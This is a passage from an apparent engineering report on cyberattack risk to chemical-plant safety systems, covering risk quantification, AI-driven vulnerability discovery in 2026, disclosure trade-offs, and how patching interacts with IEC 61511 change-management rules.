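All these calculations use an invented attack frequency, and engineers disagree about whether anyone should try to find a real one. Tantawy and colleagues think it is worth trying. Their example is a test system at Qatar University, in which industrial controllers run a simulated reactor that can overflow. A conventional analysis required the SIS to reduce the risk by a factor of 113.

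They then allowed for a 0.3% chance that a direct attack disables the SIS, and a 4.26% chance that an attacker who has taken over the control system reaches the SIS from there. This raised the required factor to 500. A design based on the conventional answer would miss its target by a wide margin, even if every component performed as specified.

Their formula also gives a limit on the chance of a successful direct attack. If that chance rises from 0.3% to a little under 0.5% and nothing else changes, no SIS can meet the target, however dependable its hardware. Money for a third sensor would then be better spent on security.

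The inputs are the weakness. Tantawy and colleagues set the probability of each attack step using their own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data for this. Near the limit, changing one probability by 0.001 changes the required factor by around 80%. They suggest estimating the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours. For outside attackers, they concede that an accurate rate is not possible and propose a probability distribution that reflects, for instance, how well known the company is.

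AI makes this kind of analysis less work but doesn't improve its inputs. Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026), in *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*, built a tool in which language models reconstruct a plant's architecture from incomplete diagrams and produce a probabilistic model of the risk. This is useful because the drawings of an old plant are often out of date. The 14 security practitioners they consulted found the tool useful and reliable, but nobody could check its probabilities against actual attack rates. An owner with such a tool could redo the analysis every month, which matters if AI also changes what attackers can do every few months.

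### Assuming that the attack succeeds

Other specialists see no point in trying to estimate the frequency of attacks. De Salis, who helps write both the IEC 61511 and IEC 62443 standards, says in *CYBER and IEC61511* (2021) that there is too little data for any quantitative assessment of attacks. He says safety authorities ask what risk remains for people "when (not if)" an attack succeeds. He has used one of the methods in IEC 61511's guidance to set SILs qualitatively for a plant under attack.

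Marszal's Security Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) Review makes this practical, though he wrote a book on it with Jim McGlone and so is not a neutral judge of its merits. The team goes back through its HAZOP and checks, for each accident, whether an attacker could cause the initiating event remotely, and then whether an attacker could defeat every safeguard. A control loop counts as hackable because it runs on a computer that communicates with others. An operator's mistake, such as adding two bags of reactant instead of three, is not hackable, and neither is a spring-loaded relief valve.

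If the whole sequence is hackable, the team looks at the consequence and can add a safeguard that no remote attacker can defeat, or set a higher target security level. Marszal suggests that level 2 may be enough for a minor injury, while an accident that could kill several people may need level 3 or 4.

De Salis says that regulators increasingly regard the HAZOP as the wrong tool for assessing attacks, whereas Marszal calls it the best place to start. In practice they disagree less than this suggests, because both begin with the plant's major accident hazards and check which safeguards an attacker could defeat.

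This approach works well even as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, because it treats any item that communicates as hackable, regardless of known flaws or the attacker's skill. The team therefore does not have to repeat its work whenever a new model finds more flaws. The method is also quick enough for a plant that already has a competent HAZOP.

Its drawback is that it treats a famous refinery and an obscure paint factory alike. An owner with thirty hackable sequences that could each kill someone gets no help in deciding which to deal with first.

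The method also gives a relief valve too much credit. Because no attacker can disable the valve remotely, Marszal says he need not worry about an accident that it guards against. The reactor would therefore drop off the list. But its valve fails one time in a hundred, and the intruder's route to a burst vessel is a hundred times more frequent than the accidental one. If an attack is certain to succeed, engineers need to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster is acceptable, as well as check that a sound safeguard exists.

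### Using bounds

A middle position is to agree on the lowest frequency an analysis may assume, instead of trying to find the true one. Process safety already has such a limit for control system failures, once in eleven years, which most companies round to once in ten.

According to Marszal, most of the industry thinks that figure is too pessimistic for hardware, and somebody complains about it in nearly every analysis meeting. The figure remains in use partly because people can change control loops without much formal review, which causes failures that hardware statistics do not capture. A company can claim a lower frequency only if it designs and maintains the loop as a SIL 1 safety-critical system, and this rule settles the argument in the meeting.

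A similar limit for attacks might prevent analysts from assuming that an intrusion that defeats every connected software layer would happen less than once a century, unless the owner removes the connection. No standard contains such a rule, and the once-a-century figure is only an illustration.

Ranges are more flexible than a single limit. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) addresses a related problem in accidental failures, where engineers know a component's total failure rate well but know very little about what share of its failures have a common cause. Robust Bayesian methods start from a set of plausible beliefs and calculate how much the answer varies across the set.

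For the reactor, suppose the team agrees only that a full intrusion happens between once in 10 years and once in 1,000. If the relief valve is the only remaining layer, the frequency of a burst vessel is between 0.001 and 0.00001 a year. The tolerable figure is 0.00001, so the reactor fails except at the lowest frequency in the range. If the owner adds a second safeguard that doesn't use software, and it also fails one time in a hundred, the range becomes 0.00001 to 0.0000001. The reactor then passes across the whole range, so the team can make the decision without agreeing on how often intrusions happen.

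Sometimes the range will straddle the tolerable figure more evenly, and then the analysis can't determine whether the risk is tolerable. A bound can also go out of date. A bound of once a century guards against an analyst's optimism, but it doesn't account for attacks becoming ten times more common. Because AI could raise the true frequency quickly, whoever sets the bound would have to review it far more often than IEC revises its standards.

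Bounds still seem the best basis for spending decisions. They need less data than Tantawy and colleagues' estimates and, unlike the Security PHA Review, they keep the numerical value of a relief valve. The review is a good way to find the sequences that need a bound.

### Changing the analysis

One simple reform would be to count all layers that share software or access as one layer. The reactor's control system and SIS would get a single credit of 0.01, and the result for a failed pump would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00001 a year. That is ten times higher than the pump's history justifies, but still ten times lower than the result for an intruder. A single rule doesn't work for both cases, because the layers are independent when the pump wears out.

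A more accurate analysis would leave the line for accidental failures unchanged, add a separate line for intrusion, and apply the rule only to the new line. The table does this for the reactor. Each layer's figure is its chance of failing, so a layer with a figure of 1 gets no credit.

| Initiating event | Times a year | Control system | SIS | Relief valve | Burst vessels a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
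| Cooling pump fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Intrusion, SIS shares access with the control system | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Intrusion, SIS has separate access | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

In the last line, the owner has given the SIS its own network, accounts and engineering laptop. The analysts therefore credit the SIS with a factor of 10 against an intruder, the same modest credit that the control system gets against accidents, and the reactor just meets the company's target. Neither the separate line nor the factor of 10 is in the standards, though the approach follows from Tantawy and colleagues' equations. A review of combined methods by the Finnish research organisation VTT covers both the integration of cybersecurity into layer analysis and the cyber version of process hazard analysis, so the main thing missing is an obligation to use them.

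Analysts would need to test for shared access, and could do so by asking whether a single stolen password, laptop, remote connection or firmware flaw would let an intruder defeat both layers. Some companies already record part of this information. ISA's *Building a Resilient World* describes one that draws its barriers on a bow-tie diagram and marks the "escalation factors" that could defeat each one, such as an unauthorised change to a trip setting. If the same factor appears under two barriers, analysts should not multiply the barriers' credits in the intrusion line.

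De Salis would go further and require safeguards of different kinds, since a technique that defeats one may otherwise defeat the next. He also wants plants to label the safeguards that matter in an attack, so that nobody alters them by mistake. But Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid varied safeguards because the variety adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely. Varied safeguards also protect less against an attacker who knows of flaws in several manufacturers' products.

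Some engineers will say that nearly every pair of digital layers shares something, perhaps a version of Windows or a contractor, so a strict analyst would give software no credit. That could happen at many older plants. The result would be unwelcome, but it would show the owner which accidents only a relief valve would prevent if the software failed, and which nothing would prevent.

The objection about priorities is stronger. Worn parts and human error cause explosions, while none of the six recorded attacks is known to have caused one. Money spent on separating networks cannot be spent on testing valves. A plant that only just meets its target for accidental failures should probably fund valve testing first. The separate line at least makes this choice visible, since both figures are in the same units on the same page.

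No change to one plant's analysis will show the risk across 200 plants. A manufacturer knows roughly how many logic solvers it has sold, but it cannot know how many sites would have only a relief valve left for protection if those solvers failed. Owners who had filled in the intrusion lines in their analyses could report that to a regulator as a single number.

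## What it means when many hidden flaws are found at once

A latent flaw is one already present in installed equipment but not yet known to its owner. Most of the shared-flaw calculations for the reactor assumed that an attacker had already found one. In 2026, people using AI found a very large number of these flaws, mostly in ordinary software, and the totals are easy to misread.

Latent flaws built up because looking for them was expensive. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, published by CERT-EU (the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions), blames decades in which software vendors put new features ahead of security. On that view, the large number of flaws now being found results from past neglect and doesn't show that software is getting worse.

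### What a discovery changes

Suppose the manufacturer of the reactor's logic solver finds a flaw that has been in the firmware since 2014. The discovery itself changes nothing in the plant, so the firmware is as likely to fail by accident as it was before.

Discovering a flaw makes a plant safer only when somebody repairs the flaw or adds another protection against it. The owner can act once the manufacturer tells them about the flaw. Attackers may learn of it from the same announcement, but they may also have known already, as they did at the Saudi refinery.

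The number of flaws found is a poor measure of danger. Plants become safer when manufacturers find and fix a thousand flaws before anyone else notices them. One flaw that only an attacker knows about can be more dangerous than all of those, but the count doesn't include it.

### The 2026 record

In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities on its own, some in decades-old code. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to let defenders learn about the flaws before attackers did. According to CERT-EU, it gave access to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, for defensive work only. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them.

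The number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. Some of the rise has more ordinary causes. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished flaws and open-source projects getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

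*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers are known to have used about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable. At a stable share, twice as many published flaws means twice as many exploited ones. The US government's much shorter list of exploited flaws has also grown faster than in 2025, with 324 additions by 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

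The percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit is also unreliable, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately does not calculate it. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without any change in what attackers do. The count of exploited flaws includes only those that somebody caught an attacker using.

Repairs are far behind discovery. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger, dated 2 November. Of 5,276 valid and distinct flaws, 217 were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to software maintainers but had no recorded fix, and 193 had not yet been reported.

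The figure of 217 is probably too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087 flaws by 30 November, which is still only about one in eight.

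Human review is the bottleneck even before repair starts. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by early November, but outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them. They confirmed 94% of those, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Plant owners would find such claims even harder to check, because they usually cannot read the firmware in their controllers.

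### How much of this concerns plants

Industrial products account for a small share of published flaws. Forescout counted just over 500 industrial advisories from CISA in 2025, covering more than 2,000 flaws, or roughly one in twenty of all the flaws published that year. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. Siemens issued 17 advisories in its monthly batch in October (Kovacs, 2026, *ICS Patch Tuesday*), but one month from one manufacturer doesn't establish a trend.

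Few of these flaws are urgent. Dragos' *Launched*, which announces the company's review of 2025, sorts industrial flaws into 3% that needed immediate action, 71% that could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protections, and 27% not worth repairing. Another Dragos summary of the same review puts the urgent share at 2%. If either share held for Forescout's total, the whole industry would face roughly 40 to 70 urgent flaws a year.

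According to the same summary, a quarter of the industrial flaws had an incorrect severity score, and 26% of advisories came with no fix or other mitigation from the manufacturer. Water utilities may be worse off. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, also reports that water systems have nearly twice as many flaws as federal records show.

All the Dragos figures cover 2025, before the large AI searches began. If 3% of flaws are urgent, a year with 2,000 flaws brings 60 urgent ones, which is manageable. At the same rate, 20,000 flaws would bring 600, which would be much harder to manage.

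That increase has been slow to reach controllers partly because they are harder to examine. A researcher can download an ordinary program, run a thousand copies in a data centre and restart any copy that crashes. Examining a logic solver often means buying one, extracting its firmware, working out its unusual communication protocols and watching what its outputs do. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* makes this case, and adds that the search needs people who understand how the hardware affects the physical process. Nozomi sells exactly that expertise, but Dragos agrees that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on ordinary IT systems. (Dragos sells it too.)

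These difficulties slow down the search for flaws, but they don't protect the plant much once somebody has overcome them. One second-hand controller is enough to study every copy of that model. AI is also getting better at working out what a program does without its source code, which is usually unavailable for firmware. Plants also contain plenty of ordinary software, such as Windows on the engineers' laptops. Firmware may include open-source components, so a flaw that Glasswing found in a shared library could be inside the reactor's logic solver without anyone at the site knowing.

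A short list of known flaws in a controller may therefore mean only that few people have looked.

More people are about to look for these flaws. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that gives its models, engineers and threat research to companies that defend industrial systems. The company acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) names the eleven founding partners. Dragos, Nozomi and Insane Cyber specialise in industrial security, and Hitachi and Rockwell Automation make equipment. The other six are general security companies and consultancies: CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC.

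Nozomi had earlier complained that Glasswing had no industrial specialists, so its inclusion answers one criticism. Constantin repeats a harder question from Axios about how the partners will test fixes without disrupting the utilities they are meant to protect. If the programme works, the number of known controller flaws will rise steeply. This won't mean that plants have suddenly become more dangerous, but their owners will have many more flaws to deal with.

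### Does finding flaws reduce risk?

Security researchers argued about this long before AI could find flaws. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) doubted that finding them was worth the effort. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install the fix. The benefit comes only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw, which seldom happens if software contains a great many flaws and people find them more or less at random. Rescorla also found no clear evidence that years of searching had reduced the supply of flaws.

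Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find such signs in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which traced flaws through fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work, over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in the oldest code became significantly less frequent, so searching did seem to be reducing the number left. But the process was slow, since the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years. Searching had still not found every flaw twenty years later, when Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years.

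The other disputed quantity was how often two searchers find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws for which somebody had written a working attack. They estimated that such a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders find about 5.7% of a given collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put the yearly figure at 15% to 20% for a different set of flaws, mainly from web browsers and phones.

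The gap between 5.7% and 15% may look like a matter for specialists, but it can decide the argument. Suppose the reactor's logic solver has ten more years to run when its manufacturer finds a flaw. If the manufacturer publishes it and the plant needs three years to install the fix, attackers know about a flaw that is still in the plant for three years. If the manufacturer stays silent and never fixes it, attackers know only after they find it themselves. Let h be the rate at which that happens and L the remaining life of the equipment. The average time at risk under silence is then:

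years at risk = L − (1 − e^(−hL))/h

The subtracted term is the average time before an attacker finds the flaw, counting at most L years.

| Chance per year that attackers find the flaw themselves | Years at risk if the manufacturer stays silent | Years at risk if it publishes and the plant repairs after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's estimate) | 2.4 | 3 |
| 15% (lower estimate from Herr and colleagues) | 5.1 | 3 |
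| 50% (illustration of widespread AI searching) | 8.6 | 3 |

The two policies break even at a little over 7% a year. Rescorla's doubt is justified for this plant if RAND's figure is right, but not if the other figure is.

Years at risk are not all equally dangerous, although the model counts them equally. After publication anybody can try to use the flaw, whereas a secret discovery may stay with one group. But owners can disconnect the device or watch it closely only if they know about the flaw. A manufacturer can warn them privately first, although a secret shared with 200 plants will probably leak.

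### The premise that AI changes

AI affects this debate most by making two searchers more likely to find the same flaw. Suppose the logic solver's firmware contains 200 latent flaws, all equally hard to find. If two human teams each find four, the chance that the second team found any given flaw on the first team's list is 4 in 200, or 2%. If two AI searches each find 100, the chance is 50%.

In practice the overlap is probably larger, because some flaws are easier to find than others, and the same flaws are likely to be easy for AI systems trained on similar material to find. This applies especially to two attackers who rent the same model, since their searches are hardly independent.

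Anthropic's ledger offers some evidence of rediscovery. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November, more than a fifth of the ledger. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaws first. The rise is what one would expect if many people were searching the same code with similar tools, but it isn't a clean measurement of rediscovery. Some duplicates may be two of Anthropic's own reports about one flaw, and because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, the rise may have been less sudden than it looks.

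Attackers are also exploiting the flaws they find sooner. Google estimates, as cited by CERT-EU, that exploitation now begins on average seven days before a fix exists, compared with 63 days after a fix in 2018. These averages cover only flaws that attackers did exploit, so they don't describe the typical flaw. They still weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, because attackers may already be using a serious flaw by the time the manufacturer announces it.

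CERT-EU expects the long-run effect to be good, because fixing a flaw removes it permanently. That is plausible for new products, which manufacturers can scan before they sell them. A plant with a fifteen-year-old logic solver benefits only after the repair, and in the meantime more people know how to attack it. For plants, AI therefore strengthens the case for finding and publishing flaws, but it also makes each year that a published flaw goes unrepaired more dangerous.

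### One finding, many products

A discovery made public in early December 2026 is hard to fit into any count of flaws. On 2 December, The Record reported that, according to US officials, AI firms had disclosed "recent discoveries" on cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and leaves out the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

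A weakness in an algorithm affects every product that relies on it, including products whose programmers made no mistakes, whereas an ordinary flaw is confined to one product or one shared component. At the reactor, the logic solver might use a digital signature to check that new firmware comes from the manufacturer. If that signature algorithm were among the weak ones, an attacker might be able to pass off their own firmware as genuine. The repair would also be awkward, because it would itself be new firmware with a signature to check. In some devices the check may be in permanent memory, and those devices would have to be replaced.

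The announcement may also change nothing at the reactor. Many older controllers accept commands without any cryptographic check, so they have no cryptographic protection to lose. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common cryptographic standard, which slightly narrows the range of systems that could be affected.

For now, owners have learned that a problem exists but not whether they have it. Attackers have learned that there is something worth looking for. Secrecy helps only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and the fact that two companies made such discoveries at about the same time suggests that this may not take long. (The statement does not say whether they found the same ones.)

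Owners can do useful work even without the names of the algorithms. They can list the places where a safety function depends on a cryptographic check, and ask each manufacturer whether it can replace the algorithm in equipment already installed. They can also ask which accidents would become possible if the check stopped working. Because that last question does not depend on the details of the weakness, it is also useful for sorting ordinary flaws.

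### Sorting flaws by the hazard they could reach

Most organisations rank flaws by a general severity score or by whether attackers are already using them. Dragos found that the scores for industrial products are often wrong, and even a correct score doesn't account for how a particular plant uses the product. Waiting for evidence of exploitation is a poor policy for a SIS, because that evidence could be an accident at another plant. *Will CVEs Remain Relevant in an AI-Driven World?* (Rogers, 2026) recommends ranking repairs by their effect on the whole business. This is better, but it can put the equipment that earns the most money ahead of equipment whose failure could kill someone.

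Plants already have a list of what could kill someone, in their hazard analyses. The following rule uses it. It is an illustration and does not come from any standard:

> For each device, engineers can assume that an attacker could make it do anything it is physically capable of, then find the worst accident that this could cause or could stop the safeguards from preventing. Every flaw that lets an attacker change the device's behaviour would get the priority of that accident.

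| Where the flaw is | Worst result | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| SIS logic solver, with a relief valve too small for the worst case | The vessel bursts | Highest |
| SIS logic solver, with a relief valve sized for the worst case | The vessel bursts only if the relief valve also fails | High |
| Control room display with no means of sending commands | Operators see false readings, but the SIS still acts | Medium |
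| Office printer with no route to the plant's networks | No accident | Normal office schedule |

The same flaw in the same logic solver can get a different priority at two plants because a valve differs in size, which no severity score could reflect.

Like Marszal's review, the rule assumes that the attack succeeds, and it remains practical when there are many flaws. A site with 60 models of connected device needs about 60 judgements, which its engineers can make before anyone announces a flaw. If the manufacturer of the logic solver then announces 40 flaws in one month, or 400 because of AI, the engineers look up one priority instead of working out one for each flaw. Someone still has to check which of the flaws let an attacker change what the device does.

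Assuming that every flaw gives an attacker full control of the device will overstate how serious some flaws are. A flaw that only freezes the logic solver is less serious if the shutoff valve closes when it loses power, and an engineer who can show this should be free to lower the flaw's priority. Full control should be the assumption until then, because working out what a flaw allows takes time and the first published description may understate it.

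A more serious difficulty is that attackers combine flaws. CERT-EU considers recent models' ability to chain several findings into one working attack a bigger danger than the number of flaws they find. A modest flaw in an engineer's laptop should get the same priority as a flaw in the logic solver if the laptop can change the shutdown logic. The printer belongs at the bottom of the table only if it has no route to the plant's networks, so the ranking is only as reliable as the site's knowledge of its own connections. When the July attacks happened, CISA had to warn utilities about modems missing from their records, so owners should probably check those connections before they trust the bottom of the list.

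## Repairing flaws in a plant that is running

Suppose the manufacturer of the reactor's logic solver publishes a patch, a firmware change that removes a top-priority flaw. An office computer would install such a patch overnight. If an engineer did the same at the reactor, the shutoff function would change without anyone checking that it still works.

### Why a patch counts as a modification

Plant safety rules treat restoring a design differently from changing it. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the US process safety regulation, which requires written procedures for managing changes "except replacements in kind". The American version of IEC 61511 has the same exception. Swapping a worn pressure sensor for another of the same model restores the design. New firmware can't be a replacement in kind, because it is meant to behave differently from the old.

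IEC (1997) set out the procedure for modifications in clause 7.16 of IEC 61508-1, and the draft third edition keeps the clause. At the reactor, the steps would be:

1. An engineer writes a request that describes the patch, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect, here overpressure.
2. The team analyses the impact on every safety function, both during the work and afterwards. It also has to consider other changes under way at the same time.
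3. Someone with the authority to do so approves or refuses the work, depending on the analysis.
4. If the patch affects functional safety, the team goes back to the appropriate stage of the safety lifecycle and repeats all the later ones. This can mean a new hazard analysis.
5. The team verifies the output of each repeated stage, then revalidates the whole function, for example by showing that the feed valve still closes within five seconds at 85 bar.
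6. The team records the request, the analysis, the test results and every document that the change affected.

Clause 17 of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) is a shorter version for process plants. It also requires the records to include tests showing that the change has not harmed the parts of the SIS that were not meant to change. Even a patch that the team rejects takes work, because the impact assessment described in ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* covers hardware, software, testing, competent staff, schedule and cost.

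The clauses set no time limit for any of this. IEC 61508's examples of reasons for a modification include systematic faults found in service, new safety legislation and changes to the process. The examples don't include a newly published security flaw, but one would still qualify because the list is not exhaustive. A careful team can spend six months repairing an accidental fault, but a security flaw can become much more dangerous on the day its details are published.

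### How a hurried repair can create a hazard

Suppose the new firmware removes the flaw by checking incoming messages more thoroughly. The checks slow the logic solver slightly, which makes no difference at most plants. But at the reactor, the feed valve now takes 5.4 seconds to close instead of 4.8, which is over the limit. Alternatively, the update might reset one setting to its factory value, so that a failed pressure sensor no longer triggers a shutdown. Neither change would be visible on the operators' screens.

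If one hurried patch in a hundred disables the shutoff function, the patch adds 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand, more than twice the 0.0044 from worn hardware. A full test after installation would find most such faults, but a team in a hurry is tempted to skip it.

Installing and testing a patch also disables the reactor's shutoff function. If each patch takes eight hours and the reactor keeps running, six patches a year raise the function's average probability of failure from 0.0044 to 0.0099, which is barely within SIL 2. A seventh moves it into the SIL 1 range. Fifty patches would leave the reactor without the function for 400 hours a year.

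This arithmetic makes patching look somewhat worse than it is, because staff can prepare for a planned outage, whereas a worn part fails without warning. According to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, plants must have compensating measures whenever a safety function is out of service while the hazard is present. A batch plant can also patch between batches, which isn't possible at a refinery that runs continuously for years.

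The IEC warns that tests written for a plant's first start-up may not be valid or feasible once it is running. For example, the original test of the reactor's shutoff function may have involved closing the feed valve, which would now interrupt production.

A patch to the control system can make a plant less safe even if nobody touches the SIS. A note in clause 17 advises owners to check whether such changes alter the nature or frequency of demands on the SIS. If patched firmware makes the pressure loop less steady, the SIS might have to act once a month instead of once a year, which gives it more chances to fail.

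### What the patching guidance covers

IEC TR 62443-2-3, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), is a technical report on managing patches in industrial control systems. It notes that a patch changes the control system, and that the change can harm safety. The report is still in use, since Standards Australia adopted it unchanged as *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 2.3* (2025).

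In the report, a patch that passes every check goes through eight states, from "available" to "installed". When Microsoft releases a Windows update, for example, the manufacturer of the control system tests it and marks it as approved, not approved or not applicable. If the manufacturer approves the update, the owner tests it, authorises it, makes it available to the site and installs it.

Owners should also keep an inventory of every device that can take updates, with its current version, and revise it at least quarterly. Quarterly revision was reasonable in 2015, but at fifty relevant flaws a year, about a dozen would appear between revisions. Owners should test patches on a system that accurately reflects the plant and install them at the next opportunity that safety and operations allow.

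The IEC accepts that an owner may delay a patch if the cost of applying it outweighs the risk it removes, especially if other protections are in place. Any decision to delay needs an end date, because the risk of leaving the patch out can rise sharply when AI makes the flaw easier to exploit, while the cost of applying it stays much the same from year to year.

The guidance begins when a patch becomes available. For the period before that, it refers readers to other parts of IEC 62443 and some of its own annexes, and it does not cover how to disclose flaws. Dragos found that many industrial advisories come without a fix, so the gap is significant.

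### How the backlog grows

Most owners install patches during shutdowns already planned for maintenance, according to IEC. These shutdowns may come quarterly, yearly or less often. In large process plants, a major shutdown of this kind is called a turnaround.

Suppose the reactor's site has a turnaround every four years. A flaw that comes to light at a random moment waits two years on average for repair. The average number of open flaws is then:

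average number open = new flaws per year × average wait in years

| Relevant flaws a year | Open on average | Open just before a turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 200 |

The table optimistically assumes that every flaw has a patch and that the site installs all the patches at the next turnaround. Suppose also that each open flaw has an independent 1% chance of being exploitable at this site. The chance that at least one is exploitable is then about 10% with ten open flaws and 63% with a hundred.

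A turnaround every two years would halve the backlog, but it would reduce production, and stopping and restarting a chemical process is itself hazardous.

The wait for a turnaround is limited, but the queue for impact analysis can grow indefinitely. If the site's engineers can complete 52 reviews a year and 60 requests arrive, the queue grows by eight every year.

Delays become serious even before that point, because reviews arrive in bunches and some take far longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a flaw's arrival to the end of its review is:

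average time in years = 1 / (reviews the team can complete per year − reviews arriving per year)

If a team can repair 52 flaws a year and five arrive, the average time from arrival to repair is about eight days. If fifty arrive, it is six months, even though that is still within the team's capacity. Raising capacity to 70 repairs a year would cut the six months to 18 days, so a plant gains a lot by hiring before arrivals exceed capacity.

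The hiring may be difficult. Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger (2026) write in *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* that people who combine deep knowledge of automation and of cybersecurity barely exist. The three work for a company that sells such expertise. They also write that operations, safety, maintenance and often quality staff must all agree before anyone touches a system, an obstacle that hiring would not remove. In June they expected critical firmware patches to arrive for many devices at once, as industrial manufacturers acted on the flaws AI had found.

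### Choices while a flaw is open

A compensating measure is a temporary or permanent protection that an owner uses instead of a repair. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, advises industrial companies to decide in advance who can approve such measures, cut production or shut down the plant without waiting for the ordinary management cycle. The table applies this advice to the reactor. Its allocation of decisions is an illustration and does not come from a standard.

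| Choice | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the SIS from other networks | Operations manager and safety engineer | The SIS works without the link, and operators can run the plant without seeing it on their screens |
| Restrict access | Control engineer and safety engineer | A complete list of legitimate connections, and a test that they still work |
| Add monitoring | Security manager and operations manager | Staff can respond before an attack causes harm |
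| Run at reduced load | Plant manager, advised by a process engineer | A calculation showing that the remaining safeguards can cope at the lower load |
| Shut down | Plant manager, or the shift supervisor in an emergency | No other choice controls the hazard, and the shutdown itself is safe |
| Accept the risk for a set time | A senior executive with legal responsibility for safety | A written reason, an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner |

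Isolation is probably the best first choice at the reactor, because the SIS can close the feed valve without help from the control system. Maintaining the isolation is harder. Lee (2026) warns in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that staff and contractors install temporary connections that become semi-permanent, and sometimes work around even one-way devices. The owner should therefore inspect the isolation from time to time, as it would any other safeguard.

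Owners can restrict access because industrial equipment usually communicates with only a few other devices. Lee recommends blocking all other connections and putting a filter in front of the vulnerable device to stop known attacks. The filter can be installed without changing the firmware, but it can detect only what its makers have specified, so it is weaker against new attacks. It can also block legitimate messages. The owner would still have to do an impact analysis of the filter, though usually a shorter one than for new firmware.

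Monitoring is the weakest choice at a plant where an accident can develop in minutes. Automating the response does not solve the problem, because Solsona Zea and colleagues point out that cutting off a suspect controller could shut down a reactor.

Running at reduced load can make an unrepaired flaw less dangerous. A relief valve that is too small for the worst case at full feed may be large enough at half feed. A flaw in the logic solver would then drop from the highest priority to the next. The process engineer has to check this for the particular chemistry, because in some reactions unreacted material can build up at a low feed rate and release its heat later.

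Shutting down is the safest choice only if the plant has a safe state and can reach it. A water utility that stops its pumps may lose the pressure that keeps contamination out of its mains.

Accepting the risk is legitimate if someone does it openly. Gilbert + Tobin expect that after a serious incident, the board would be judged more on whether it had a defensible way of making decisions, with clear thresholds and timely action, than on whether its security was perfect. A signed decision with an end date is good evidence of such a process. If nobody discusses an open flaw, the plant is still accepting the risk, but with no end date.

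IEC 61511 could give owners more help with these choices. It requires compensating measures when a safety function is out of service, but a function with an open flaw still works, so the requirement does not apply. Owners could treat a safety function as out of service once a highest-priority flaw is known in a device that an attacker could reach. If the rule covered more flaws, an SIS with a hundred open flaws would always be under exceptional measures, and staff would soon stop paying attention to those measures.

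### Manufacturers' duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

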